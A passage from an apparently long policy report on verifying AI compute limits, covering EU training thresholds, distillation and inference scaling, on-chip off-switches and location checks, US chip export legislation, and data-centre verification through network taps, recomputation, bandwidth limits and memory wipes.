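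A fixed threshold can also become too low as training compute grows. According to Ansari, the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, which is a factor of 64 over three years. More and more models therefore pass the EU's threshold, including some that are no longer close to the most advanced. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold, though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

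Which of these matters more depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act targets whichever models are the most advanced at the time, so it makes sense to raise its threshold as the field progresses. A treaty to prevent dangerous systems targets a fixed level of danger, so its threshold would have to keep falling. The EU's experience is therefore a poor guide to running a treaty, except that it shows how slowly a government may update a threshold even when the law requires it.

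### Compute after pretraining, and distillation

Developers increasingly improve their models after pretraining. The EU's count covers further training but not the compute used to run the finished model. This omission matters because "reasoning" models give better answers when they run for longer on a question. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that growth in this use of compute would "derail" governance by training thresholds. In another version of the paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he claims only that it could "potentially undermine" them.

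Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea with published benchmark results during a fellowship run by MIRI's governance team. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 output tokens to score 70 percent. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of about 14. Either way, someone who trained with a tenth of the compute a cap allows could make up the difference on this test by generating more tokens for each answer.

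The substitution has limits. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stop improving after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute do better at every token count. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one, but on another benchmark the smaller model gained more. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful, and the evidence supports this for the hardest tasks, which are probably the ones that matter most for safety. But the comparison is rough because it groups models of different ages, so some of the advantage he attributes to training compute may come from newer models' better methods.

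Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, which gives it some of the larger model's ability for much less compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of the smaller model doesn't have to count the compute that trained the larger one, so a model can inherit abilities from a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP while its reported total stays below 10²⁵. The rule exists because counting the compute of every ancestor would classify many small and harmless models as systemic risks. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is meant to catch the exceptions, but it works only if someone identifies them.

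Ord also worries about a loop in which a model thinks for a long time, its best answers become training data for a successor of similar size, and the successor repeats the process. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether companies do this, but he found that it is getting cheaper. The cost of running one standard set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The EU's rules would capture part of such a loop because private synthetic data counts towards the total, but a law that counted only pretraining would miss it.

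### Training spread over many sites

Most large training runs take place in large data centres, where chips can exchange data quickly. Rahman's modelling suggests that a determined developer could spread a large run across many smaller facilities, with some loss of efficiency, by using newer training methods that need much less communication between sites.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP still counts as 10²⁶ if it is spread across fifty buildings, and an honest developer would report the same figure. But a regulator would find it harder to detect a developer who doesn't report, since satellites may miss the smaller sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods makes the more general point that indirect checks are hard to make robust against cheating while algorithms and distributed training keep improving.

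Rahman mostly proposes measures that deal with people, money and equipment: whistleblower protection, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and a duty to register clusters according to their memory as well as their speed. These seem more promising than better satellites, because a project on this scale still has to buy many chips and employ staff who know what the chips are for.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this case from "decentralised" training, in which volunteers or a loose community contribute the computing power. The law could be hard to apply even to an entirely open decentralised run, since there may be no single developer to notify the regulator or pay a fine.

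### How much of this safety researchers can claim

Compute thresholds are now used in law, which is the last delivery stage, though without independent verification. If they count as a product of technical AI governance, that makes them its most widely adopted one.

The formulas came from outside technical AI governance research. The Commission's guidelines cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) for the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That paper is about how performance improves as developers add parameters, data and compute. The hardware formula is ordinary engineering arithmetic. MIRI's governance team could not have originated the thresholds either, because it began work in February 2024, after the American order was issued and the EU had settled on its number.

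Other researchers have a better claim. People worried about catastrophic risk were arguing for controlling AI through compute before these laws existed, and outside experts advised the Commission on its guidelines. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has spent much of his career on extinction risks, chairs the scientific panel that can alert the Commission to dangerous models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Such people plausibly made the thresholds happen sooner or made them better. But the Commission says it uses compute because it is easy to estimate, and officials looking for a simple rule might have thought of that without help.

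One more researcher could still do useful work here. The Commission has to revise its threshold at some point, and the rules on distillation and modified models need people who understand both training and law. This work suits former alignment researchers better than chip security does, and it requires no laboratory. If alignment is nearly impossible, however, a better reporting threshold would not stop anybody from building a dangerous system. Its main value then would be in preparing for a compute cap, because a government that already collects compute figures has the definitions and staff to administer one. The American order laid this groundwork, but a new president revoked it within days of taking office.

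## Mechanisms on the chip: metering, off-switches and location checks

Compute thresholds rely on what developers report. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could give a regulator something more reliable than those reports, such as a chip that counted its own operations, would not run without permission or proved its location. By December 2026 Nvidia was checking the location of some of its chips, but as far as published work showed, meters and off-switches that could withstand tampering by a chip's owner existed only as designs.

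### Three ways to meter or limit a chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, or "security blocks", across an AI chip. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data, and it works only while somebody keeps authorising it:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and keeps its piece of the chip switched off.
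2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is a licence that works only for that request.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit, and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block switches its piece of the chip off again.

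The chip is off by default because nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room.

The blocks take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5 percent. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. He may well be right, but even blocks five times as large would take up only 2.5 percent of the chip. Running the system could be more of a burden. If a million such chips renewed every block's licence twice a day, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences daily.

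To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Lasers or sudden voltage changes can make a circuit skip a check, and an ion beam can rewire it, but the attacker would have to succeed thousands of times on each chip. Attacks that work on every chip at once are more dangerous, and a design flaw, a backdoor added at the factory or a stolen signing key would make them possible. Losing the key would be just as bad, because every chip would stop permanently. Petrie suggests backing up the key and requiring several parties to cooperate to use it.

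An off-switch of this kind can't detect what the chip is computing. In the earlier example of a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 chips, each chip performs 3 × 10²¹ operations, but a chip that spent the same ninety days answering customers' questions could perform just as many. To enforce a cap on training, somebody would still have to work out which chips were working together and on what.

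Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a version that would be quicker to deploy. It puts the licence check in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain common security features, as the H100 appears to. However, an attacker would have only one check to defeat, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips might still be hard.

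Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are more ambitious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor can monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, count operations and enforce rules. It can also sign statements about the work, such as how much compute a training run used, without revealing the model. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign anything. A stricter version also destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it.

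FlexHEG could support a claim that a chip did no undeclared work, if the declared work accounts for every operation the chip performed. A treaty would need this kind of evidence, and an off-switch can't provide it.

Nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if a guarantee processor handled all its traffic. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor would also need a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and its own protection in case an attacker got through the enclosure. Different parties could make the processor and the enclosure, which might help two countries that distrust each other's hardware. But the design depends on a single processor, whereas Petrie's uses thousands of blocks. The guarantee processor's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise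 on security and think a high standard of physical protection could take several years.

The cheapest option is to reuse counters that chips already have. The H100 counts its operations, memory accesses and data traffic, and measures its power use. With some extra logic, the chip could compare its operation count with a licensed maximum and stop on reaching it. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined cheat. It might be good enough for a cloud company reporting to its own government, but a rival state could probably falsify the count.

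### Checking where a chip is

Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. Each landmark places the chip inside a circle, and with several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

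The owner can delay a reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer. Ordinary network delays also enlarge the circle in which the chip could be. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km around Singapore doesn't reach the Chinese mainland, so a reply within 10 milliseconds is enough to show that a chip isn't on the mainland. But Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds. A chip that really was across the city might miss that limit if its network were slow.

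The calculation also assumes the signal travels through fibre. Radio and laser links through the air carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner who built one could be up to 1,500 km away. Ansari regards spoofing equipment on a large scale as a theoretical concern for now.

The check locates the key, which isn't necessarily where the chip is. If the owner can copy the key out of the chip, a cheap computer in Singapore can respond to the check in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The check also can't show who is using the chip. Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US Commerce Department issued a separate rule against this in November.

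Location checks are cheap. Ansari cites a study estimating that a software version using a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

### Who would try to break them

The protection a mechanism needs depends on who owns the chip. A company that wants to avoid fees or paperwork would mostly attack the software, and Ansari thinks existing methods such as signed firmware can deal with that in principle. A well-funded private group could also attack the hardware with equipment that anyone can buy. A state could edit the circuits in a specialised laboratory, but only one chip at a time. It would do better to insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip produced.

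Ansari concludes that these mechanisms don't have to be tamper-proof. Companies and private groups will mostly comply if cheating costs more than complying. For states, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, which is also the principle behind nuclear inspections. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a country had tampered with 1 percent of its chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. This only works if inspectors can recognise the tampering and the chips are in a building they know about.

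### How long the mechanisms would take

Ansari's review of 20 hardware mechanisms (April 2026) uses four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | On-chip metering, off-switches, FlexHEG |
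| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that need several governments' keys |

The mechanisms that treaties need most, including on-chip metering, off-switches and proof of training (cryptographic evidence of how a developer trained a model), all still require R&D. Most of the mechanisms that could be deployed now depend on cooperation or legal powers that rival states lack. These readiness ratings come from one researcher's reading of the literature, not from hardware tests. Where sources disagreed, the researcher used the more cautious rating.

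According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If the firms had started in December 2026, the chips would have become widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

That could easily be too late. The median forecast in MIRI's 2023 poll puts artificial general intelligence in 2032. Others expect very capable AI sooner. Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, includes a scenario in which an "intelligence explosion" is visibly approaching by 2028 or 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If that date is plausible, firmware or devices attached to existing data centres offer more hope than new chips.

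The four-year rollout estimate may be too pessimistic. If chip production doubled every year, chips less than two years old would make up three-quarters of all those ever made. But a secret project could use older chips, and an off-switch built into next year's chips would not affect the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The example training run needs 20,000 chips, about 0.1 percent of that total.

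The delay also matters because the United States can only require mechanisms in chips it has some control over. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He fears that new security requirements would drive more customers to Chinese suppliers. As a precedent, he cites the export rules Congress imposed on satellites in 1998, after which foreign manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts. The shipment figures don't show that American rules caused Huawei's growth. But with shipments this large, a treaty would have to cover Chinese chips too, and American engineers can't add a mechanism to those without China's cooperation.

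A halt might not need off-switches on the chips, because once all the chips are in monitored buildings, somebody can cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found kill-switches in only four. On-chip mechanisms would let permitted work continue with fewer inspectors, which might make governments more willing to sign. They are therefore more useful for an agreement that allows some AI development than for a complete halt.

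### Where things stood in December 2026

The US Chip Security Act would require companies to secure exported AI chips against smuggling. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill when Eastland wrote, so the act was not law. The act will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

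The Chip Security Act is weaker than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House committee approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department chooses the mechanism, which could be a location check by signal, but periodic inspections would also count. It has two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it wants to. If the act became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030. Eastland reports that the text changed little before it went into the defence bill.

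Rehman, a campaigner who admits to having no legal experience, makes two sensible criticisms of the act. Inspections should come at short notice, because otherwise owners can move the evidence. The Commerce Department should also be required, not just allowed, to record the location and user of every exported chip, because these records could later help to verify a treaty. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government itself would spend little, about $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

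In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

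Nvidia's next move supports his account. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's server collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, the program also provides cryptographic evidence that the components are genuine. The software estimates location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

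Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5 percent of Epoch AI's count. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Location checking is already in use, but none of these reports mentions outsiders trying to cheat the software. Such a test would be especially useful because the software runs on servers that the customer controls.

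FlexHEG is less developed. Ansari's review found no working prototype as of April 2026, and no one has since shown one that survives an attack.

### Suspected backdoors

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

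The Chip Security Act is unlikely to reassure China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the bill as being about "winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). China has good reason to distrust a location check designed to keep chips out of the country, even though it could use the same technology as one designed to verify a treaty.

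Letting both sides examine the technology could help rule out hidden functions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board believes that several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes, and FlexHEG's designers recommend making the guarantee processor's design open source.

If the US government holds the key to an off-switch, the Chinese government will see the switch as a backdoor, even if it works exactly as advertised. The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would therefore have a group of governments control the licences that chips need to run, with all or most of them having to approve. If approval has to be unanimous, any one government can shut down everyone's chips, and if a majority is enough, an alliance can shut down its rivals' chips. Letting each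 government license its own chips would avoid both problems, but then the switch wouldn't restrain any government.

Plan A accepts, at least as an eventual goal, a mutual veto that would let either the United States or China halt the chips in the monitored data centres at any time. This would make it hard for either to break the agreement and race ahead, but a country that used those chips for its armed forces or its economy would give its rival a way to disable them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no comparable power over nuclear plants. Ansari therefore considers remote disablement politically speculative, whatever its technical prospects.

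### Surveillance and concentrated power

Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia". Ansari reports that researchers in the field warn that monitoring could expose private data or trade secrets, large AI companies could use the rules to keep out competitors, and oppressive governments could misuse chip registries. Countries with few chips of their own would have little influence over these measures.

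The Astral Codex Ten essay replies by comparing Plan A's rules with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, which annoys doctors but has not created a surveillance state. The essay estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation, though a chip expert consulted for the essay thought it would start from the 20th. Most people would not own anything the rules covered, since an H100 costs about $40,000 and phones and laptops contain nothing like it. The essay adds that the Trump administration introduced several intrusive chip controls in January 2026, including identity checks on customers, and hardly anyone objected.

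Plan A acknowledges some drawbacks. If production of consumer devices nearly doubled, governments might have to tax the devices or require them to use chips that can't train AI. After 2030, the plan would also ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and ignore the parts meant to spread it.

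The comparison with medicines is a good answer to the charge of mass surveillance, because the rules apply to factories and data centres and not to ordinary people's computers. It doesn't answer the worry about power well, because an off-switch could disable chips that are already in use. A drug regulator can stop a pharmacy from buying more Xanax, but has no similar power over the pills already on the shelf.

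The essay has a better argument about power, which is that doing nothing could concentrate it even more. If one company wins the race to build superintelligence, that company or its government could end up with more control over everyone else than any chip regulator would have. The strength of this argument depends on whether the race would have a single winner. If several companies in several countries would stay close competitors anyway, a shared off-switch could create the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent.

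## Checking what a data centre runs: network taps, recomputation and memory wipes

New on-chip mechanisms would take years to spread, so some researchers want to monitor the chips that data centres already have. They would record all the data that enters and leaves a data centre, and later rerun a small sample of its work to check whether the owner had described it honestly. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Naci Cankaya, June 2026) combines these methods into a single design for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Plan A relies on several of the same methods.

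Cankaya wants a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using components they can already buy. It should cost less than a tenth as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than a hundredth. Neither country should have to trust a chip from the other. No one has yet built the whole system.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks an AI model in a monitored data centre to summarise a contract. A network tap sits on the cable between the servers and the outside world.

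1. The request passes through the tap on its way in, and the summary passes through on its way out. Both are mixed up with all the other traffic on the cable.
2. The tap computes a hash of each small group of data packets. A hash is a short string of digits that works like a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the contract would change the hash completely, and nobody can work back from the hash to the contract.
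3. The tap sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the Verifier. A splitter on the fibre gives the Prover an identical copy of the signal, so the Prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is not leaking anything.
4. The Prover keeps the data, along with a manifest that states what each stretch of hashes contains.
5. Days or months later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the Prover's data centre.
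6. The Prover has to supply the matching data, plus the model and the settings that produced the summary.
7. The room holds at least three separate computers: one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and applies the treaty's rules.
8. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the room and both sides see it. When nothing is wrong, the result might contain only the hashes that the Verifier asked about.

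The contract never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. If the Prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different summary, or the three computers' results don't match, somebody has to investigate.

The design doesn't rely on chips that both countries trust, because a saboteur can hide a flaw in a chip where even an electron microscope would probably miss it. A fibre splitter is two strands of glass fused together, so inspectors from both countries can examine it and be reasonably sure that it only splits the light. The computers in the sealed room can be simple too. The Verifier's machine sends the heavy calculation to an ordinary AI chip without the answer that the Prover claimed, so even a chip that someone has tampered with can't copy that answer to fake a match.

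A tap makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the data centre, but it doesn't prevent the work itself. A Prover could try to smuggle the results out in unused parts of the packet headers or in the timing of the packets, so Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that rewrites the headers and re-times the traffic. The headers need random numbers, which either side could use to carry messages, so both sides generate them together through a procedure that works like a coin toss.

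Data can also leak through radio signals and power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could keep these leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not stop them entirely. At one kilobit a second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak. However, a good idea for a training method is much shorter than a model, and the Verifier's computers in the sealed room handle the Prover's secrets directly. Even a few bits leaked from that room could matter, so it needs much stricter protection than the rest of the building.

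### Why a hidden cheat is easier to deter

The parties to such a treaty would include some of the most capable hackers in the world, and no system could block everything they might try. Cankaya argues that it doesn't need to. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. A country that wants to break a treaty while appearing to keep it has to escape notice every time. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such a party a covert adversary. It has no reason to cheat if

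chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If the chance of detection is 95 percent, the loss from being caught only has to be slightly larger than the gain from cheating, but at 10 percent it has to be more than ten times as large. The Verifier can raise the chance of detection by adding more checks, even weak ones. Three independent checks that each catch a cheat half the time will together catch 87.5 percent of cheats. Real checks may share weaknesses, though, and a government could practise on a replica of the system until it found a reliable way to evade them.

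The argument is weakest when a government expects superintelligence to give it a decisive lead, because it might then accept any penalty that its rivals could still impose. It might also stop hiding, expel the inspectors and race to build it. Verification can't prevent that, though it would give the other side some warning.

### How much a random sample can catch

The chance of detection depends on how much work the sealed room can rerun. Suppose the room has 1 percent of the data centre's compute, and rerunning a computation there takes ten times as much compute as the original run because the room's chips have to imitate the Prover's. The room can then check one computation in 1,000. A cheat could expect to complete roughly 1,000 illicit computations before the room picked one of them. The chance that the room picks none of the first 1,000 is 37 percent, and the chance that it picks none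 of the first 3,000 is 5 percent.

A thousand computations is very little if each one is small. Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 chips might handle 17 billion requests a day, or about 1,000 every five milliseconds. But if a single computation could run for a month, one would be enough to train a model. The rules therefore have to limit how much compute each computation can use.

Checking far fewer than one in 1,000 records can still be useful, because the number of checks a Verifier needs doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

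In this data centre, a tenth of a percent is equivalent to 200 chips. At the speed and utilisation of the earlier training example, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. However, the cheat would have to escape detection again every day. If the Verifier made 3,000 new checks daily, its chance of going undetected for a week would be less than one in a billion. Sampling is therefore better at stopping long projects than at preventing a single bad answer.

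These figures assume that a check always recognises a violation. They also apply only to monitored chips, since taps cannot sample the traffic of an undeclared data centre.

### Telling a fault from a violation

A failed check might mean that the Prover cheated, that a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or that the software mishandled an unusual case. At one check per 1,000 computations, the sealed room in this example would make 17 million checks a day. If one in a million failed for innocent reasons, there would be 17 false alarms a day.

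Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the treaty, but the Verifier can't dismiss them all without making it possible to cheat undetected. Repeating the check would expose an error made in the sealed room, but would not help if the error occurred in the original computation.

Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn which faults to expect, and to agree on a series of steps that each disclose more until they can attribute a problem to error or malice. Nobody has written that procedure yet, and it would also have to deal with deliberate faults. If the Verifier's computer is set up to disagree with the others, no verdict leaves the room, and the missing verdict could itself signal "yes" or "no" to somebody outside. The two sides would therefore need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

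### What the taps would cost

The taps themselves are cheap. In Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), a unit of 256 chips produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Most of the outgoing data is packaging, which brings each token to about 250 bytes and the total to 96 megabytes a second. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would send out around 600 gigabits a second.

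In case real traffic is much heavier, Cankaya costs a system with 100 times that capacity:

- 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each, to read and hash the traffic: $750,000
- 300 optical transceivers at $450 each: $135,000

The $885,000 total covers only materials and is about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost. Guards, sealed rooms, filters and installation would add a good deal, but the total would have to reach about $93 million to equal 1 percent of the data centre's cost.

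Taps on the links inside a data centre would catch work that the outer taps might miss. They would cost more, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the data centre's total cost for links to storage and 0.2 to 1.5 percent for links between chips. Traffic between chips is too heavy to record in full, so the taps on those links would have to sample it.

Network taps can also miss traffic between chips in the same rack, which often travels over copper wires that are harder to split than fibre. Manufacturers are putting a growing number of chips into each copper-linked group, and some of Google's systems connect more than 9,000 chips within a single group. If the Verifier tapped only the links between groups, it could miss an entire training run that took place inside one. The Verifier would then have to rely mainly on the taps at the outer edge.

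Similar equipment is already in commercial use. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to record and timestamp its traffic. But the exchange trusts its own equipment, and nobody has built a version for two parties who distrust each other. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months.

### Getting the same answer twice

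Recomputation works best if it reproduces the original output bit for bit. This is hard because AI chips round their results as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If you round to three significant digits after every step, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, but adding the two fours first gives 1,010. If the Verifier has to accept small differences, the Prover can hide messages in them.

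Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that the differences are mostly predictable. They depend on the type of chip, the model, the software, how the chips divide the work, and how many requests they process together. Only the last of these changes during inference, and recording it takes one whole number per pass through the model. To demonstrate this, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates a chip's rounding for a model with 4 billion parameters. The program is not yet fast, but speeding it up seems to need only ordinary engineering.

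Some developers already accept some loss of performance to get repeatable results, for their own reasons. DeepSeek reports a minimal loss from software that gives the same output every time, and Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5 percent. Both results are for training runs, which suggests that the overhead is manageable in training too.

*OVIG* (2026) is more pessimistic about training, and considers exact replay hard to deploy where engineers have heavily optimised the process. It proposes rerunning parts of the training on different hardware and comparing the gradients (the adjustments training makes to a model). The check accepts differences up to a limit based on honest runs. That may be good enough for a customer checking whether a contractor did the job, but rival states might again use the tolerated differences to cheat. An agreement that banned all large training runs could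 mostly avoid this problem because inspectors would only have to check inference.

### Limits on bandwidth

Inspectors could also try to make training impractically slow, without examining any of the work. Training a model on many racks of chips requires the racks to keep exchanging updates. Racks that answer customers' questions send and receive mostly text, which takes up very little space. The 385,000 tokens a second in the earlier example would need only about 1.5 MB a second if each token took four bytes and the operator removed the extra data sent with them.

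Inspectors could therefore disconnect the fast network between racks and limit each rack's remaining connection to 10 MB a second. An update to a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Sending it out of the rack at 10 MB a second would take 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. If each training step normally takes ten seconds, sending a full update after every step would make training about 10,000 times slower.

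A determined developer, though, would compress its updates and send them less often. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed their updates to 1/146 of their 32-bit size and sent them only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion parameters, each update would shrink to about 27 gigabytes and take about 46 minutes to send. The 30 steps before it would take five minutes, so the limit would make training only about ten times slower. This extrapolation is rough because Covenant-72B was much smaller than the most advanced models and its training used 20 copies of the model at once, while a large data centre would need thousands.

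*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out a bigger problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the compute goes into the attempts, which are inference. A developer could run the attempts on the 95 percent of its chips that inspectors monitor, and train the model on the results using a hidden 5 percent.

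The hidden chips would have to send the improved model back to the monitored ones, so limiting incoming traffic would help, but it would also restrict legitimate uses. An AI system that processes video of a computer screen or controls a robot needs far more incoming data than one that processes text. A system that generates video also needs more outgoing data.

### Memory wipes

Bandwidth limits work better if the racks' memory is also wiped regularly. If inspectors had each rack wiped every few hours and then reloaded with an approved model, the rack could keep only as much training progress as it was able to send out between wipes.

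Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a first attempt to prove that a machine has erased its memory. Amodo, an engineering company, uses a method that makes it pointless for the Prover to cheat:

1. The Verifier sends a random starting number.
2. The Prover's machine uses it to calculate billions of 32-byte labels, each of which depends on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The Verifier asks for the labels at random locations and allows one millisecond for each answer.

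If the machine had kept something else in one of those locations, it would have to recalculate the missing label. On Amodo's server, the main processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, but recalculating a label takes at least 65,536 hashes, so the answer would arrive too late.

The method is slow because it calculates about 2,000 labels for every one it keeps. The simplest version would have taken 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes. Amodo made it much faster by dividing the memory into chunks and filling them in parallel. Based on tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, Amodo estimates that a tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks.

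The disks are much slower. Amodo's 1-terabyte test drive was advertised at 4,000 MB a second but averaged 160 mebibytes a second over the whole disk, so filling it took about an hour and a half. At that rate, filling 15 terabytes would take more than 24 hours. This estimate is based on one drive and on writing the data in sequence. Newer drives working in parallel might be much faster, and a data centre could avoid the problem by keeping its disks outside the monitored racks.

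Amodo also ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 of the roughly 2,000 megabytes of main memory and the attached drive. This shows that the method works on a simple machine with a cooperative owner, but a hostile owner would have more options. A nearby server can supply data in one or two microseconds, far less than the millisecond allowed, so inspectors would have to wipe every connected machine at once or unplug the connections. Disks also have spare capacity that the computer can't normally reach. Amodo has not yet worked out how long the questioning would take, and it had to correct its first results because they left out part of the security requirement.

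### Zero-knowledge proofs

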